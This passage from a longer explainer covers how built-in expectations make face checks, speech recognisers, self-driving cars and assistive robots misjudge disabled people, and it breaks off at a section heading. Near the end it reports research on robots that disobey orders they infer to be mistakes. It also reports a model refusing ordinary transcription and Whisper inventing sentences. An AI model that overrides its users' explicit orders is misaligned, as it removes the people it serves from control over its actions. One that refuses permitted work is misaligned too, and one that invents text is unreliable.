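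A person who is rejected at least knows that something has gone wrong, and a member of staff can take over if one is available. The rejection may also reflect appropriate uncertainty, since a low matching score can mean either that the face is someone else's or that the software can't determine whether it matches. It becomes a confident error when the system treats that uncertainty as proof of fraud. One survey participant couldn't open a bank account because an app "would not approve that I was human". Another had a job offer but couldn't upload identification for the required background check because identity apps did not accept their face as real. A misreading can be harder to notice than a rejection, because the program continues as if it had read the face correctly.

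Some fixes avoid the faulty assumption. According to Che, Apple lets people turn off the requirement to look at the phone with their eyes open when unlocking it. This probably makes it easier for someone else to unlock the phone while its owner is asleep. In 2025 the Supreme Court of India ordered alternatives to identity checks that require blinking. Login.gov, the US government's sign-in service, lets people prove their identity in person.

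## Speech recognition for people with speech impairments

Speech recognition software relies heavily on expectations about language to transcribe recordings, because many words sound alike and everyday recordings are noisy. When someone's speech is unclear, those expectations can lead the software to replace the person's words with more common ones or add sentences nobody spoke.

### How a recogniser weighs sound against language

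For decades, recognisers had two separate parts. An acoustic model estimated how well the sound fitted each possible sequence of words, and a language model estimated how common each sequence was. The recogniser then chose the words with the highest

score = log P(sound | words) + λ log P(words)

The first term is the evidence and the second is the prior, and λ sets the strength of the prior. At λ = 1 the formula is Bayes' rule in logarithms. (In the scanning programs, λ multiplied the correction towards the measurements, so a larger value had the opposite effect.)

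Suppose someone says an unusual phrase that resembles a common one. The unusual phrase scores 3 units higher on how well it matches the sound, and the common one scores 5 units higher in the language model. If the language model's weight, λ, is 0.5, its 5-unit difference shrinks to 2.5, so the unusual phrase scores 0.5 units higher overall and has a 62% probability. At λ = 1, it scores 2 units lower and has a 12% probability. These probabilities assume that the scores are natural logarithms and that there are no other candidates.

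Engineers usually picked λ by trying several values on recordings with known transcripts. A value that works for typical speech can fail when the sound is less distinct. If slurring cuts the unusual phrase's acoustic advantage from 3 units to 1, the phrase loses at λ = 0.5 as well. It would win only with λ below 0.2, and a prior that weak would let through many mishearings elsewhere.

Most advanced systems now use a single network trained on recordings and their transcripts. It writes the text piece by piece, giving each possible next piece a probability based on the recording and the text so far. Doing this well requires learning which words tend to follow which, so the network acquires a language prior although nobody built one in. Its output probability has no separate language term, so there is no λ to turn down. Some newer systems attach an audio encoder to a large language model, whose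 language prior comes from far more text than any set of transcripts contains.

### What dysarthria, aphasia and stuttering change

Dysarthria is a disorder of speech muscle control, with causes such as cerebral palsy, Parkinson's disease, stroke and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS). It makes consonants imprecise, vowels distorted, and rhythm and stress unusual. About 170 people in 100,000 have dysarthria, according to *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (Alsayegh and Masood, 2026). Dysarthria mainly weakens the first term in the formula.

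Aphasia is a language disorder caused by brain damage, often from a stroke. Many people with aphasia pronounce words clearly but struggle to find them, so their recordings contain fragments, restarts and long pauses. A correct transcript has no text for the pauses.

People who stutter repeat or prolong sounds, or get stuck before them. The words themselves may be clear, but "h- h- he" is rare in written text, so a language prior favours plain "he".

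A speaker with aphasia may want a transcript that leaves out repetitions and fillers. For *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026) asked six people with aphasia how software should transcribe a sentence that began "H- h- he he wanted to, they were um, ball" before the speaker tried the last part again. All six preferred "He wanted to, they were having a ball." A therapist tracking someone's recovery would need the version with the repetitions. The choice also affects which software appears more accurate. For speakers with aphasia, OpenAI's Whisper was more accurate than Amazon's service when the researchers kept the repetitions and fillers, but less accurate when they removed them.

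### Sentences that nobody spoke

The best-known evidence of a language prior overriding the audio comes from an early version of Whisper. In spring 2023, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (*Careless Whisper*, 2024) ran it twice on 13,140 short recordings from interviews with 437 people, some with aphasia and some without. They then checked by hand the transcripts that differed between the runs and were longer than what the person had said.

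One speaker said "pick the bread and peanut butter." Whisper transcribed the recording twice and got most of the sentence right each time, but it added an instruction about softened butter in one run and about egg wash in the other. After a sentence about Cinderella dancing with the prince, it added "Thank you for watching!" Koenecke and colleagues link such phrases to online videos in the training data for OpenAI's systems. About 38% of the transcripts with invented text contained something potentially harmful, such as violence, a made-up illness or a false web address.

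Whisper invented text in 1.7% of the recordings of people with aphasia and 1.2% of the other recordings. The true rates were probably higher, because the method missed invented text that was identical in both runs. Pauses seem to explain part of the difference. On average, 41% of each recording had no detectable speech for speakers with aphasia, compared with 15% for the other speakers. In the researchers' statistical model, a difference of that size multiplies the odds of invented text by about 1.3.

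Whisper invented text for 187 recordings, and services from five other companies invented nothing comparable for the same recordings. But the researchers chose these recordings because Whisper failed on them, so the comparison would miss any on which only another service failed.

By December 2023, after OpenAI had updated Whisper, it invented text for only 12 of the 187 recordings, nine of them from people with aphasia. Whisper had invented text in 312 of 374 earlier transcripts of the same recordings, so chance can't account for the drop. The follow-up by Mei and colleagues used transcripts from October 2023, before the update, and confirmed 56 cases of invented text, 53 of them from speakers with aphasia.

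### Later versions and recordings without speech

Recordings without speech directly test the language prior, because the system must have invented any text it produces. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a test in which a later version, Whisper large-v3, produced text for 40.3% of such recordings. The text included subtitle phrases, applause markers and animal noises. The study behind that figure, *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025), also compiled a list of common hallucinations for software to delete. But the software would miss hallucinations that aren't on the list, and it might delete a "thank you" that someone actually said.

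Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, found that the same version produced invented text for 86.9% of recordings in a different set of sounds. A simple classifier could use the output of Whisper's audio encoder to separate the recordings that led to invented text from those that didn't. This suggests that useful evidence was present in the network but had too little effect on the transcript, as with an overweighted prior. Shifting the encoder's internal activity away from the pattern linked to invented text cut the rate to 27.3%, with a small loss of accuracy on real speech.

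Another fix is to check whether each transcribed word takes up any time in the recording. *CrisperWhisper* (2024) describes a version of Whisper that gives exact timings for each word. On the recordings from *Careless Whisper* that had triggered invented text, this version invented nothing harmful, but it got stuck repeating words in 10 recordings. Deleting anything shorter than 50 milliseconds removed the repetitions, since invented words have almost no sound to match.

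### Error rates by severity

Invented sentences are rare compared with ordinary mistakes. The usual measure of both is

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words spoken

Alsayegh and Masood tested eight commercial services on 732 phrases and sentences from eight people with dysarthria. They collected the results in September 2025 and first released the benchmark that December. The table shows results for four of the services, with each recording's error rate capped at 100%.

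| | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AssemblyAI | 1.7% | 18.2% | 51.8% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 1.6% | 17.7% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 17.9% | 60.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.3% | 22.5% | 65.7% |

GPT-4o and Gemini are general-purpose language models that accept audio. They did worse on severe dysarthria than the two dedicated recognisers, even though one might expect their wider knowledge of language to help them work out unclear words.

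Some of GPT-4o's errors came from switching languages. It transcribed "Usually minus several buttons" as "Lygau mae sawl bacyns", and it wrote in a language other than English for 38 of the 284 recordings of severe dysarthria. A short instruction to transcribe the English speech word for word largely stopped this and lowered its error rate to 54.5%, and a longer one lowered it to 52.9%, the same as Whisper's. The longer instruction didn't help Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose error rate on moderate dysarthria rose from 22.5% to 27.1%.

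The averages don't show how widely error rates varied between recordings. Across all eight services, 10% of the transcripts of severely dysarthric speech were perfect and 28% had error rates of 100% or more. Only four of the speakers had severe dysarthria, and their average error rates ranged from 49% to 78%. The results may also be out of date for services that have since changed their models.

Mei and colleagues found a similar gradient for aphasia. Averaged over six services, the word error rate was 7% for people without aphasia, 13% for those with fluent aphasia and 21% for those with non-fluent aphasia. Whisper ranked third of the six on the mildest type and last on the most severe, though only 12 people had the most severe type.

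### Telling a model the diagnosis

A listener who knows that a speaker has cerebral palsy can allow for imprecise consonants. This knowledge should change the first term of the scoring formula, because a blurred sound becomes more probable given the words the person actually said.

Moure, Pokel and colleagues tested whether models can use information about a speaker's condition to recognize impaired speech in *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (May 2026). They gave ten models 11,218 recordings of people with Parkinson's disease, ALS, cerebral palsy or Down syndrome. Some prompts named the diagnosis and described its usual effects on speech. Others added a clinician's ratings of the speaker, such as how imprecise the consonants were. None of the models improved meaningfully, and several got worse.

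The researchers then replaced the correct profile with other text of about the same length. The table gives word error for two models.

| Added to the prompt | Voxtral Small | Gemma 4 E2B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.9% | 30.2% |
| The speaker's own profile | 18.9% | 37.2% |
| Profile of someone with a different condition | 19.0% | 38.3% |
| Unrelated text | 17.0% | 36.1% |
| More transcription instructions | 15.3% | 30.2% |

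The wrong profile hurt Voxtral Small's performance almost exactly as much as the right one did. Much of the harm seems to come from adding any text to the prompt that isn't an instruction.

Moure and colleagues also counted hallucinations, which they define as transcripts with a word error rate above 100%. When the prompt included the diagnosis, the share of hallucinations fell from 27.9% to 2.9% for Audio Flamingo 3 and rose from 3.9% to 17.5% for a version of Gemma 4 4B that reasons in writing before it answers. Neither change is much evidence about the language prior.

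Audio Flamingo 3 had been putting "The spoken content of the audio is" before its transcripts. If a two-word command is transcribed correctly, those seven extra words raise the word error rate from 0% to 350%. The prompt with the diagnosis also told the model to output only the transcription, which removed the preamble. A plain instruction without the diagnosis gave the same word error rate, 16.2%.

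The longer prompt interfered with Gemma's written reasoning. Some of the reasoning ended up in the output, and parts of the transcript went missing. The word error rate rose from 30% to 51%, but only from 29% to 32% without the reasoning step.

A few failures did reflect the content of the profile. Some models produced repetitions like those the profile described, as if it had biased them toward transcribing a stutter. Another model, Gemma 4 12B, often treated the recorded speech as a request addressed to it. With a clinical profile in the prompt, it refused about 24% of the time overall and for 52% of the recordings of commands to digital assistants.

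### Wrong expectations or undecodable sounds

When a speaker with severe dysarthria said "The misguided souls have lost their way", GPT-4o transcribed it as "The soldiers have lost." The transcript is fluent, so a reader has no reason to doubt it. The error could come from an overweighted prior, if the model detected the sounds of "misguided souls" but replaced them with something more common, or from weak perception, if it detected only fragments and filled the gaps with likely words. Both would produce fluent text, so fluency alone can't show which one caused the error.

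Alsayegh and Masood's longest prompt included an instruction to write unclear words as they sounded instead of guessing. Removing that instruction hardly changed GPT-4o's error rate on severe speech (52.9% with it and 53.1% without). If the model had been decoding the sounds correctly and then overriding them, the instruction might have helped. The result is only weak evidence against this explanation, since models often ignore instructions.

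Other errors don't resemble a preference for common phrases. For "They carried me off on the stretcher", Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote "They they came me on, you know, on and on and on and on", followed by more nonsense. Transcripts by people who know the speaker well would help show how much of the recorded sentence is intelligible. If they could make out the words, the fault would lie with the system.

### Giving the sound more influence

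Some repairs are meant to restore the balance that λ used to control. Kuang, Zheng and colleagues described one in *Likelihood-Constrained Acoustic Reranking for Training-Free Hallucination Mitigation in LLM-Based ASR* (August 2026). At each step of writing the transcript, the system keeps the most probable next piece of text, plus any others at least 55% as probable, and picks the one that best matches the part of the recording the network is attending to.

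Suppose a system gives "soldiers" a probability of 50% and "souls" 30%. Since 30 is 60% of 50, the method keeps "souls" as a candidate and chooses it if it fits the sound better. If "souls" had only 20%, the method would discard it however well it fitted.

Kuang and colleagues tested this on 8,800 cases in which one of four systems had translated mixed Chinese and English speech, obeyed a command instead of transcribing it, repeated itself or left out most of the speech. An automatic detector stopped flagging 39–57% of these failures, depending on the system. When the researchers compared the transcripts that were no longer flagged with what the person had said, 28.8% were accurate, 52.0% contained ordinary recognition errors, and most of the rest were still serious failures. Only about 13% of the 8,800 cases therefore became accurate transcripts.

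The 52.0% suggests that many failures had two causes. The system still misrecognised words after it stopped translating or following instructions, so weak perception may also have contributed. Reranking may have introduced some of these errors too.

The method needs no retraining and little extra computing, and it changed error rates on ordinary speech by no more than about 0.15 percentage points. Limiting the candidates is essential, because one system's word error rate rose by more than 600 percentage points when it chose purely by acoustic fit. The researchers didn't test the method on impaired speech, where the match between sound and text would be less reliable.

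*Contrastive decoding* compares the system's predictions for the real recording with its predictions for an altered one. Kuang and colleagues' Whisper-CD uses noise, silence and a time-shifted copy of the recording for this comparison. Text that the system still rates as likely when the real speech is missing probably comes from the prior, so the method lowers its score.

The earlier example shows how this can restore λ. A single network that follows Bayes' rule favours the common phrase by 2 units, since the prior's 5 outweigh the sound's 3. Given silence, it favours the common phrase by the full 5. Subtracting half of the silent score from the original leaves the unusual phrase ahead by 0.5 units, the same result as at λ = 0.5. A real network's response to silence is only a rough measure of its prior, and each altered recording requires extra computation. Kuang and colleagues also tested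 a related method that needs less computation and compares layers within the network. By the detector's count, it fixed 46% of one system's failures, while acoustic reranking fixed 53%.

### Adapting the system to the speaker

Training on impaired speech has produced larger gains. Moure and colleagues trained a small set of weights added to Voxtral Small and tested the model on speakers who weren't in the training data. Word error fell from 13.9% to 6.7%. The audio encoder stayed the same, so the improvement came from better use of information the encoder already extracted. The language part may have learned to interpret distorted sounds, to rely less on the word patterns it had learned before, or to favor the kinds of sentence in the dataset.

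After training, the word error rate was 3.1% for mildly affected speech and 13.1% for moderately affected speech, but still 62% on the 21 severe recordings. The rate ranged from 3.7% for speakers with Parkinson's disease to 18.0% for those with cerebral palsy.

The researchers also trained a version with clinical profiles in some of its prompts. It did no better overall, and it was as accurate with the wrong person's profile as with the right one. But adding a profile lowered word error by about 12 percentage points on the hardest recordings and raised it slightly on easy ones. Moure and colleagues think that any profile prompts the model to recover likely words from poor sound, much as if someone had raised λ. Using profiles only for the hard recordings would have cut overall word error from 6.7% to 6.0%, but the researchers needed the correct transcripts to identify those recordings. They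 also warn that such recovery can make a person's speech more fluent but change its meaning, which is especially serious when a device speaks for that person.

A system can also adapt to one person. Moure and colleagues cite another team's system, based on Gemini 2.5 Flash, that reached a word error rate of about 5% after receiving a few examples of the speaker's voice. That team used different test recordings, so the figure isn't directly comparable with 6.7%. Alsayegh and Masood cite an older form of speaker adaptation that cut errors by about 37%. The user has to provide recordings with correct transcripts, even though speaking may be tiring. Someone with ALS may have to do this again as their speech changes.

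## Vehicles and robots that predict how people will behave

A car or robot that moves among people has to predict where they will be in a few seconds. Its software combines what a person has done so far with a prior about what people usually do. It may assume that pedestrians cross at crosswalks, or that someone reaching for a cup moves straight towards it. When the assumption is wrong for a particular person, the machine can hit them or override what they are trying to do.

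### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo, was travelling at about 45 mph (72 km/h) with a human operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and its *Vehicle Automation Report* describes how the software labelled the woman and where it predicted she would go.

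| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switched between vehicle and other | Switched between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
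| 1.2 | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane |

She was walking across the road the whole time, but none of these predictions had her crossing it. Two design choices caused this. The software gave each object a goal based on its label, so it predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. It gave objects labelled "other" no goal and treated them as stationary. It also used an object's earlier positions to predict its path, but discarded them whenever the label changed, so each relabelling erased the record of her movement towards the car's lane.

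The software never labelled her a pedestrian. Even if it had, it would not have given her a goal, because it assigned goals only to pedestrians near a crosswalk. It could have predicted her path from her observed movement only if it had kept the label "pedestrian" from one moment to the next.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her. By 1.2 seconds she was fully in the car's path and the plan no longer worked. The software then withheld braking for one second, a delay Uber had added to keep false alarms from making the car brake hard. By then, the car could no longer avoid her within its braking limits. Because it was not designed to brake hard merely to soften a collision, it sounded an alert, planned a gentle slowdown, and hit her at 39 mph.

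A correct prediction would have helped even 2.5 seconds before impact. The car needed roughly 42 metres to stop from 45 mph, given that the software could brake at up to 7 m/s² and had to build up braking force gradually. Based on its recorded speeds, the car was about 48 metres from the woman at 2.5 seconds, when the software predicted that she would travel along the next lane. At 1.2 seconds, it was about 22 metres away.

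### A path that none of the labels allowed

The software kept changing its label for the woman, so it wasn't confidently wrong about what she was. Suppose it had expressed its doubt properly, with a 40% chance that she was a vehicle, 30% a bicycle and 30% something unknown. It would then have predicted, from the labels alone, a 70% chance of movement along the lane, a 30% chance of no movement and no chance of crossing. The crash is therefore better described as a case of an excluded hypothesis than of excess confidence. Better sensor data did not correct the prediction, as with the body templates that could not represent a missing forearm.

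The exclusion wasn't complete, because the software could have predicted a crossing from the movement of a pedestrian it had labelled consistently. But it failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, which looks like weak perception, and it discarded the positions that would have shown where she was heading.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes. It also removed the one-second delay and allowed hard braking to reduce the force of a collision. Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through the new version. It reported that the software identified the woman as a pedestrian from 88 metres away, predicted that she would cross, and started braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. The test used the same crash that had prompted the changes. Because it included all the changes at once, it can't show how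 much the better path prediction contributed.

The prediction failure was only one of the causes. The NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), lists the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because her phone distracted her. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the pedestrian or lessen the impact. It also cited Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of its operators, Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing, and the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired. Uber had also removed a safeguard by disabling the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving.

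### A wheelchair moving backwards

Designers can plan for common behaviour such as crossing away from a crosswalk, but some people move in ways that few designers would think of. In *We Count*, a talk given during the COVID-19 pandemic, Jutta Treviranus describes a friend who propels her wheelchair backwards through intersections, effectively but erratically. Treviranus, who directs a research centre on inclusive design at OCAD University in Canada, says that in 2015 she tested several models for guiding automated vehicles on this case. All of them would have driven on and hit her friend. The developers told her to come back after they had trained the models on more data about people in wheelchairs. When she did, the models gave the same result "with greater confidence". She attributes this to the added data, from which the models had learned that people in wheelchairs move forward.

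That explanation is arithmetically plausible. Suppose a model has been trained on 10 wheelchair users, all moving the way they were facing, and estimates the odds of forward movement as 11 to 1. It then gets a brief view of someone moving backwards, which favours backward movement by 50 to 1. The model should now put the probability of backward movement at 82%. If it has been trained on 1,000 wheelchair users, all moving forwards, its prior odds are about 1,001 to 1, and the same evidence raises that probability to only 5%. The extra data about typical users has strengthened the prior and made the model less accurate for this person.

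However, this is one researcher's account of her own test. She doesn't name the models or give any figures, so nobody can check how confident they were or why. In an earlier article, *Start your machine learning engines and race to the edge!*, Treviranus (2017) describes a friend, Adam, who also travels backwards in his wheelchair. She predicts that machines will misunderstand him but doesn't mention testing any. *Addressing Disability and Ableist Bias in Autonomous Vehicles* (Moura, 2022), a policy brief for a disability rights organisation, retells the story of the test as anecdotal evidence but adds that the system failed to recognise the woman as a person. That would be weak perception, whereas Treviranus's talk describes a wrong expectation about which way the woman would go.

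People make the same mistake about Adam. Treviranus writes that when Adam approaches an intersection, well-meaning pedestrians sometimes grab his wheelchair, turn it around and push him back onto the sidewalk. A driving model that learned from typical human behaviour, or from human judgments about it, would have little chance of learning to avoid this mistake.

### The standard model of a person

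Many robots predict people by assuming that they are trying to achieve something and mostly choose sensible ways to do it. The usual formula is

probability of an action ∝ exp(β × value of the action)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The robot calculates exp(β × value) for every available action, then divides each result by the sum of all the results to get that action's probability. The value measures how well an action serves the person's goal. If the goal is a place, for example, a step that shortens the remaining walk has a high value. The number β sets how reliably the person picks the best action. At β = 0 the person acts at random, and when β is large they almost always choose the best action.

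A robot that doesn't know someone's goal can also use the formula to infer it, by comparing how probable their actions would be under each possible goal and then applying Bayes' rule. Many assistive robot arms work out which object a user wants this way. The higher β is, the more each movement counts as evidence about the goal.

Suppose a user with a tremor steers a robot arm towards one of two objects, a cup and a phone. The robot's model initially gives both objects the same probability of being the target. Moving towards the object the user wants has a value 1 higher than moving towards the other. The user wants the cup, but the tremor sends the first two moves towards the phone.

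With β fixed at 3, each move towards the phone is about 20 (e³) times as likely if the user wants the phone as if they want the cup. After two such moves, the odds are 403 to 1 in favour of the phone, so the robot assigns a 99.8% probability to the wrong goal.

Now suppose the robot considers it equally likely that β is 0 or 3 for this user. If β is 0, two moves towards the phone have a probability of 25% whichever object the user wants. If β is 3, the probability is 90.7% for a user who wants the phone and 0.2% for one who wants the cup. Averaging over the two values of β gives 57.9% and 12.6%, so the robot is 82% sure that the user wants the phone. It is still wrong, but much easier to correct, because if the third move goes towards the cup, its confidence in the phone drops to 57%, compared with 95% for the robot with β fixed at 3.

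The robot with fixed β gives the user's movements too much weight as evidence about the goal, because its prior is that people move accurately. Allowing for β = 0 helps if the tremor is random, but a tremor that always pulls the same way makes the user's moves look purposeful. After four moves in a row towards the phone, even the robot that allows for β = 0 assigns 93% probability to the wrong goal.

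### Inferring β from behaviour

A robot can also estimate β while it watches someone. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) treats β as a measure of how well the robot's model currently explains a person's behavior. The person may be perfectly rational but have a goal the robot doesn't know about.

The robot is a small drone that flies through a room where someone is walking. It assumes the person is taking the shortest route to a known place, and a parameter, β, sets how strongly it expects each step to follow that route. At β = 10, a step that adds half a metre to the walk is only 0.7% as probable as a step straight towards the goal. At β = 0.05, it is 98% as probable. The robot keeps about ten candidate values of β and updates their probabilities after each step, shifting towards high values when the step is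 direct and low values when it is a detour. It then predicts the person's position by weighting all the candidates by their probabilities. When β is probably low, the predictions spread out and the drone leaves more room. The probabilities also drift back towards equality over time, so the robot gives less weight to old behaviour and can regain confidence.

Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people in three situations, then replayed the walks to a simulated drone. They compared robots using the new method with robots whose β was fixed at 0.05 or 10.

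When people walked straight to a known goal, all three robots did about equally well. When people had to walk around a coffee spill that the robots didn't know about, the robot that inferred β almost always kept a safe distance and also reached its destination sooner than the other two, which came closer to the person. In the third situation, people walked to two known goals and then to one missing from the robot's list. Inferring β saved several seconds, but all three robots came about equally close to the person.

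The robot with β = 0.05 came too close to people avoiding the spill, even though it was supposed to be unsure of its model. This may be because a robot with a low β still makes a specific prediction, which is that the person will step in random directions and so stay near where they started. A person who walks purposefully around a spill doesn't fit that prediction either.

Inferring β makes the robot less certain when all its hypotheses fit badly, which is useful when the true one is missing. But it also doesn't add the missing goal or spill to the robot's model, and it requires the robot to compare its predictions with what the person then does. Uber's software discarded that comparison every time it changed a label, so a method like this would have had little data to use in Tempe.

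### Extending the method to learned predictors

The drone's model of walking was simple enough to write by hand. Newer vehicles predict other drivers with neural networks trained on recorded traffic, and these networks have no β. In *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions*, Nakamura and Bansal (2022) add one to Trajectron++, a network that predicts how a driver will steer and accelerate. The network gives one bell curve for steering and another for acceleration, each with a centre and a variance (the square of its spread). Nakamura and Bansal divide the variance by β. At β = 1 the prediction is unchanged, and at their minimum of 0.03 the curve is almost six times as wide.

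Suppose a driver's acceleration is three standard deviations from the predicted value. Considering acceleration alone, this value is about 14 times as probable under the wide curve as under the original one. If the two curves were equally credible before, the wide one is now 93% probable. The method uses these probabilities to average the two values of β. The result is about 0.10, which makes the next prediction roughly three times as wide as the network's own. A surprise therefore lowers the system's confidence, unlike in the standard formula for combining a bell-curve prior with a reading.

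The researchers picked two unusual scenes from a collection of 1,000 traffic recordings and simulated an automated car approaching at 21 metres per second (76 km/h). In one, another driver made a U-turn from the far right lane. The network had expected that driver to stay still or move off slowly. With the inferred β, the automated car detected the conflict 52 metres before the stop line and stopped normally. Without the inferred β, the automated car detected the conflict only 10 metres before the line, braked as hard as it could and crashed.

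In the other scene, a driver ran a stop sign while nearby cars stayed still. The network had used those stationary cars as evidence that this one would wait too. Using the inferred β moved detection from 6 to 48 metres before the line and again prevented a crash.

These are large improvements, but Nakamura and Bansal chose the scenes because they expected the network to fail on them, and they set the minimum value of β by hand so that the car was safe in both scenes. They didn't measure how often the method would make a car brake for no reason in ordinary traffic. This matters because engineers may respond to false alarms by weakening the safeguard, as Uber did with its one-second delay.

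### Options that the person doesn't have

A robot can misjudge someone even if it has the right β and the right list of goals. To learn from a choice, it also needs to know what else the person could have chosen. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its bright packaging caught their eye, and who never noticed a cheaper packet with more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will conclude that they like bright packaging and high prices.

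A robot can easily make the same mistake about someone with a disability. Suppose a wheelchair user takes a long ramp because the short route has stairs. The robot initially assigns equal probability to the person preferring short routes and preferring long ones. It uses β = 1 and gives the preferred route a value 2 higher than the other. If its model includes the stairs as an option, it then assigns an 88% probability to a preference for long routes. The person had no choice, so the probability should have stayed at 50%.

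Freedman and colleagues measured the effects of such mistakes in small simulated grids. A simulated person showed the robot a route across a grid that contained lava. The robot then inferred what the person cared about and planned its own route. The table compares this robot with one that knew the person's real options, on a scale where reaching the goal is worth 2. A negative loss means the mistake happened to help.

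| Options the robot assumed | Did the person have the best one? | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Only some of the person's options | Yes | 0.04 |
| All of them, plus others | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some of them, plus others | Yes | −0.001 |
| All of them, plus others | No | 0.23 |
| Some of them, plus others | No | 2.06 |

The typical loss was zero in every row, because a somewhat wrong belief often still led to the same route. The high average in the last row comes from a few very large losses, the worst nearly 25. In one example, the person had only bad routes to choose from and took the least bad. The robot's list included that route and several better ones, but none of the worse ones. The person's route was the longest on the list and had the most lava, so the robot inferred that the person wanted a long route with lava.

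Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers err towards assuming too many options, since a longer list is more likely to include the worse ones the person rejected. That advice doesn't help the wheelchair user, who had only one route and rejected nothing. Any list that adds a better route makes the ramp look like a deliberate choice of something worse. The researchers also generated most of the option lists at random, so the averages don't measure how often each mistake would occur with real people. They recommend that robots check their assumed options with the person, which would resolve the case of the stairs with one question.

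### Users with consistent biases

The standard model allows for random mistakes, but people also make consistent ones. They may plan only a few steps ahead or overestimate their control over events. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with several such biases and had a robot infer what they wanted. When the robot treated a biased person as someone who makes random mistakes, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored the person's behaviour and kept its prior.

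One simulated person could plan only four steps ahead, so they headed for the nearer of two rewards without considering the far one. The robot assumed that they had considered both, and concluded that the far reward couldn't be worth much more to them than the near one. More observations of the same kind would have strengthened that conclusion.

The best response to this problem is to model the bias. Chan and colleagues found that a robot with the right model of a person's bias could learn more from them than from a perfectly rational person. In their example, a simulated driver merging into traffic had one of four possible sets of preferences. A driver who planned well ahead merged in much the same way whatever their preferences, so the robot learned almost nothing and gave the true preferences a probability of about 25%, the same as guessing. A short-sighted driver left the road to overtake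 if they cared a lot about speed and merged normally if they cared less, so the robot could raise the probability of the true preferences to about 50%.

The same reasoning applies to the user with the tremor. Suppose the robot knows that the tremor pulls towards the phone, so that the user moves that way half the time when they want the cup and 98% of the time when they want the phone. Two moves towards the phone are then weak evidence, and the robot is 79% sure that the user wants the phone. If the third move is towards the cup, the robot becomes 87% sure that the user wants the cup, which is correct, because the user made that move against the pull. With β fixed at 3, the same three moves left the robot 95% sure that the user wanted the phone.

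A rough model of the bias may be enough. In many of the simulations, the robot did much better than with the standard model when it assumed the right kind of bias, even if it got the strength wrong. It also did better when it assumed a somewhat different form of short-sightedness from the real one.

It is hard to find out which bias a real person has. Chan and colleagues used simulated people because nobody knows a real person's true preferences well enough to check the robot's answer, and real people have several biases at once. Someone who takes the nearer reward might be short-sighted or might prefer it, and their behaviour alone may not show which. A tremor is easier to identify because the user can steer towards targets whose positions the robot already has, and the robot can measure how their movements differ from a direct path.

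### Robots that override correct orders

If people make mistakes, a robot that understands what they want might serve them better by sometimes disobeying. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved this under ideal conditions in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017). In their setup, a person repeatedly orders a robot to take one of several actions. The robot uses the orders to infer the person's preferences, then takes whichever action it calculates they would like best. If the person sometimes gives a bad order and the robot's model of them is correct, this robot does better on average than one that always obeys.

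The result can reverse when the model is wrong. In the simulations, each action had ten features that mattered to the person, but some robots considered only a few of them. Those robots disobeyed too often, and some did worse than if they had followed every order. Suppose someone tells a feeding arm to take a roundabout path because one side of their face is painful to touch. If the arm's model includes only speed and spilling, it can't represent the reason for the order, so the arm treats the order as a mistake and takes the direct path.

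Including features in a robot's model that don't matter to the person does much less harm than leaving out features that do. Robots with extra features were more obedient than they needed to be, but they still did better than robots that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving robots a model with too many features rather than one with too few.

Getting β wrong can be harmless, depending on how the robot estimates preferences. One method uses no prior about what people want and picks the preferences that make the orders so far most probable. Because the formula multiplies β by the value, assuming half the true β doubles all the estimated values and leaves the best action unchanged. A robot that also uses a prior over preferences can choose a worse action when β is wrong, because β then determines how much weight the orders get relative to the prior. Using a prior is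 therefore more fragile when the model is wrong, even though it is ideal when the model is correct.

Milli and colleagues also devised a test for missing features. A robot that uses the method without a prior should nearly always agree with the first order it gets, since some set of preferences will usually make that order the best choice. In the test, the robot obeys its first ten orders and checks, for each one, whether it would have agreed if it had seen only that order. If it often would not have agreed, its model probably lacks something the person cares about, and it keeps obeying. In simulations, the test improved results for robots with missing features and, after the trial period, did not worsen results for robots without them.

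However, a robotic arm that follows every movement of the joystick also reproduces a user's tremor. Someone with a tremor needs the arm to correct some movements, while someone with an unusual goal needs it to leave similar movements alone. After only a few moves, the robot may be unable to tell these users apart, and neither following every movement nor confidently correcting them suits both.

### Assistive arms that show what they have inferred

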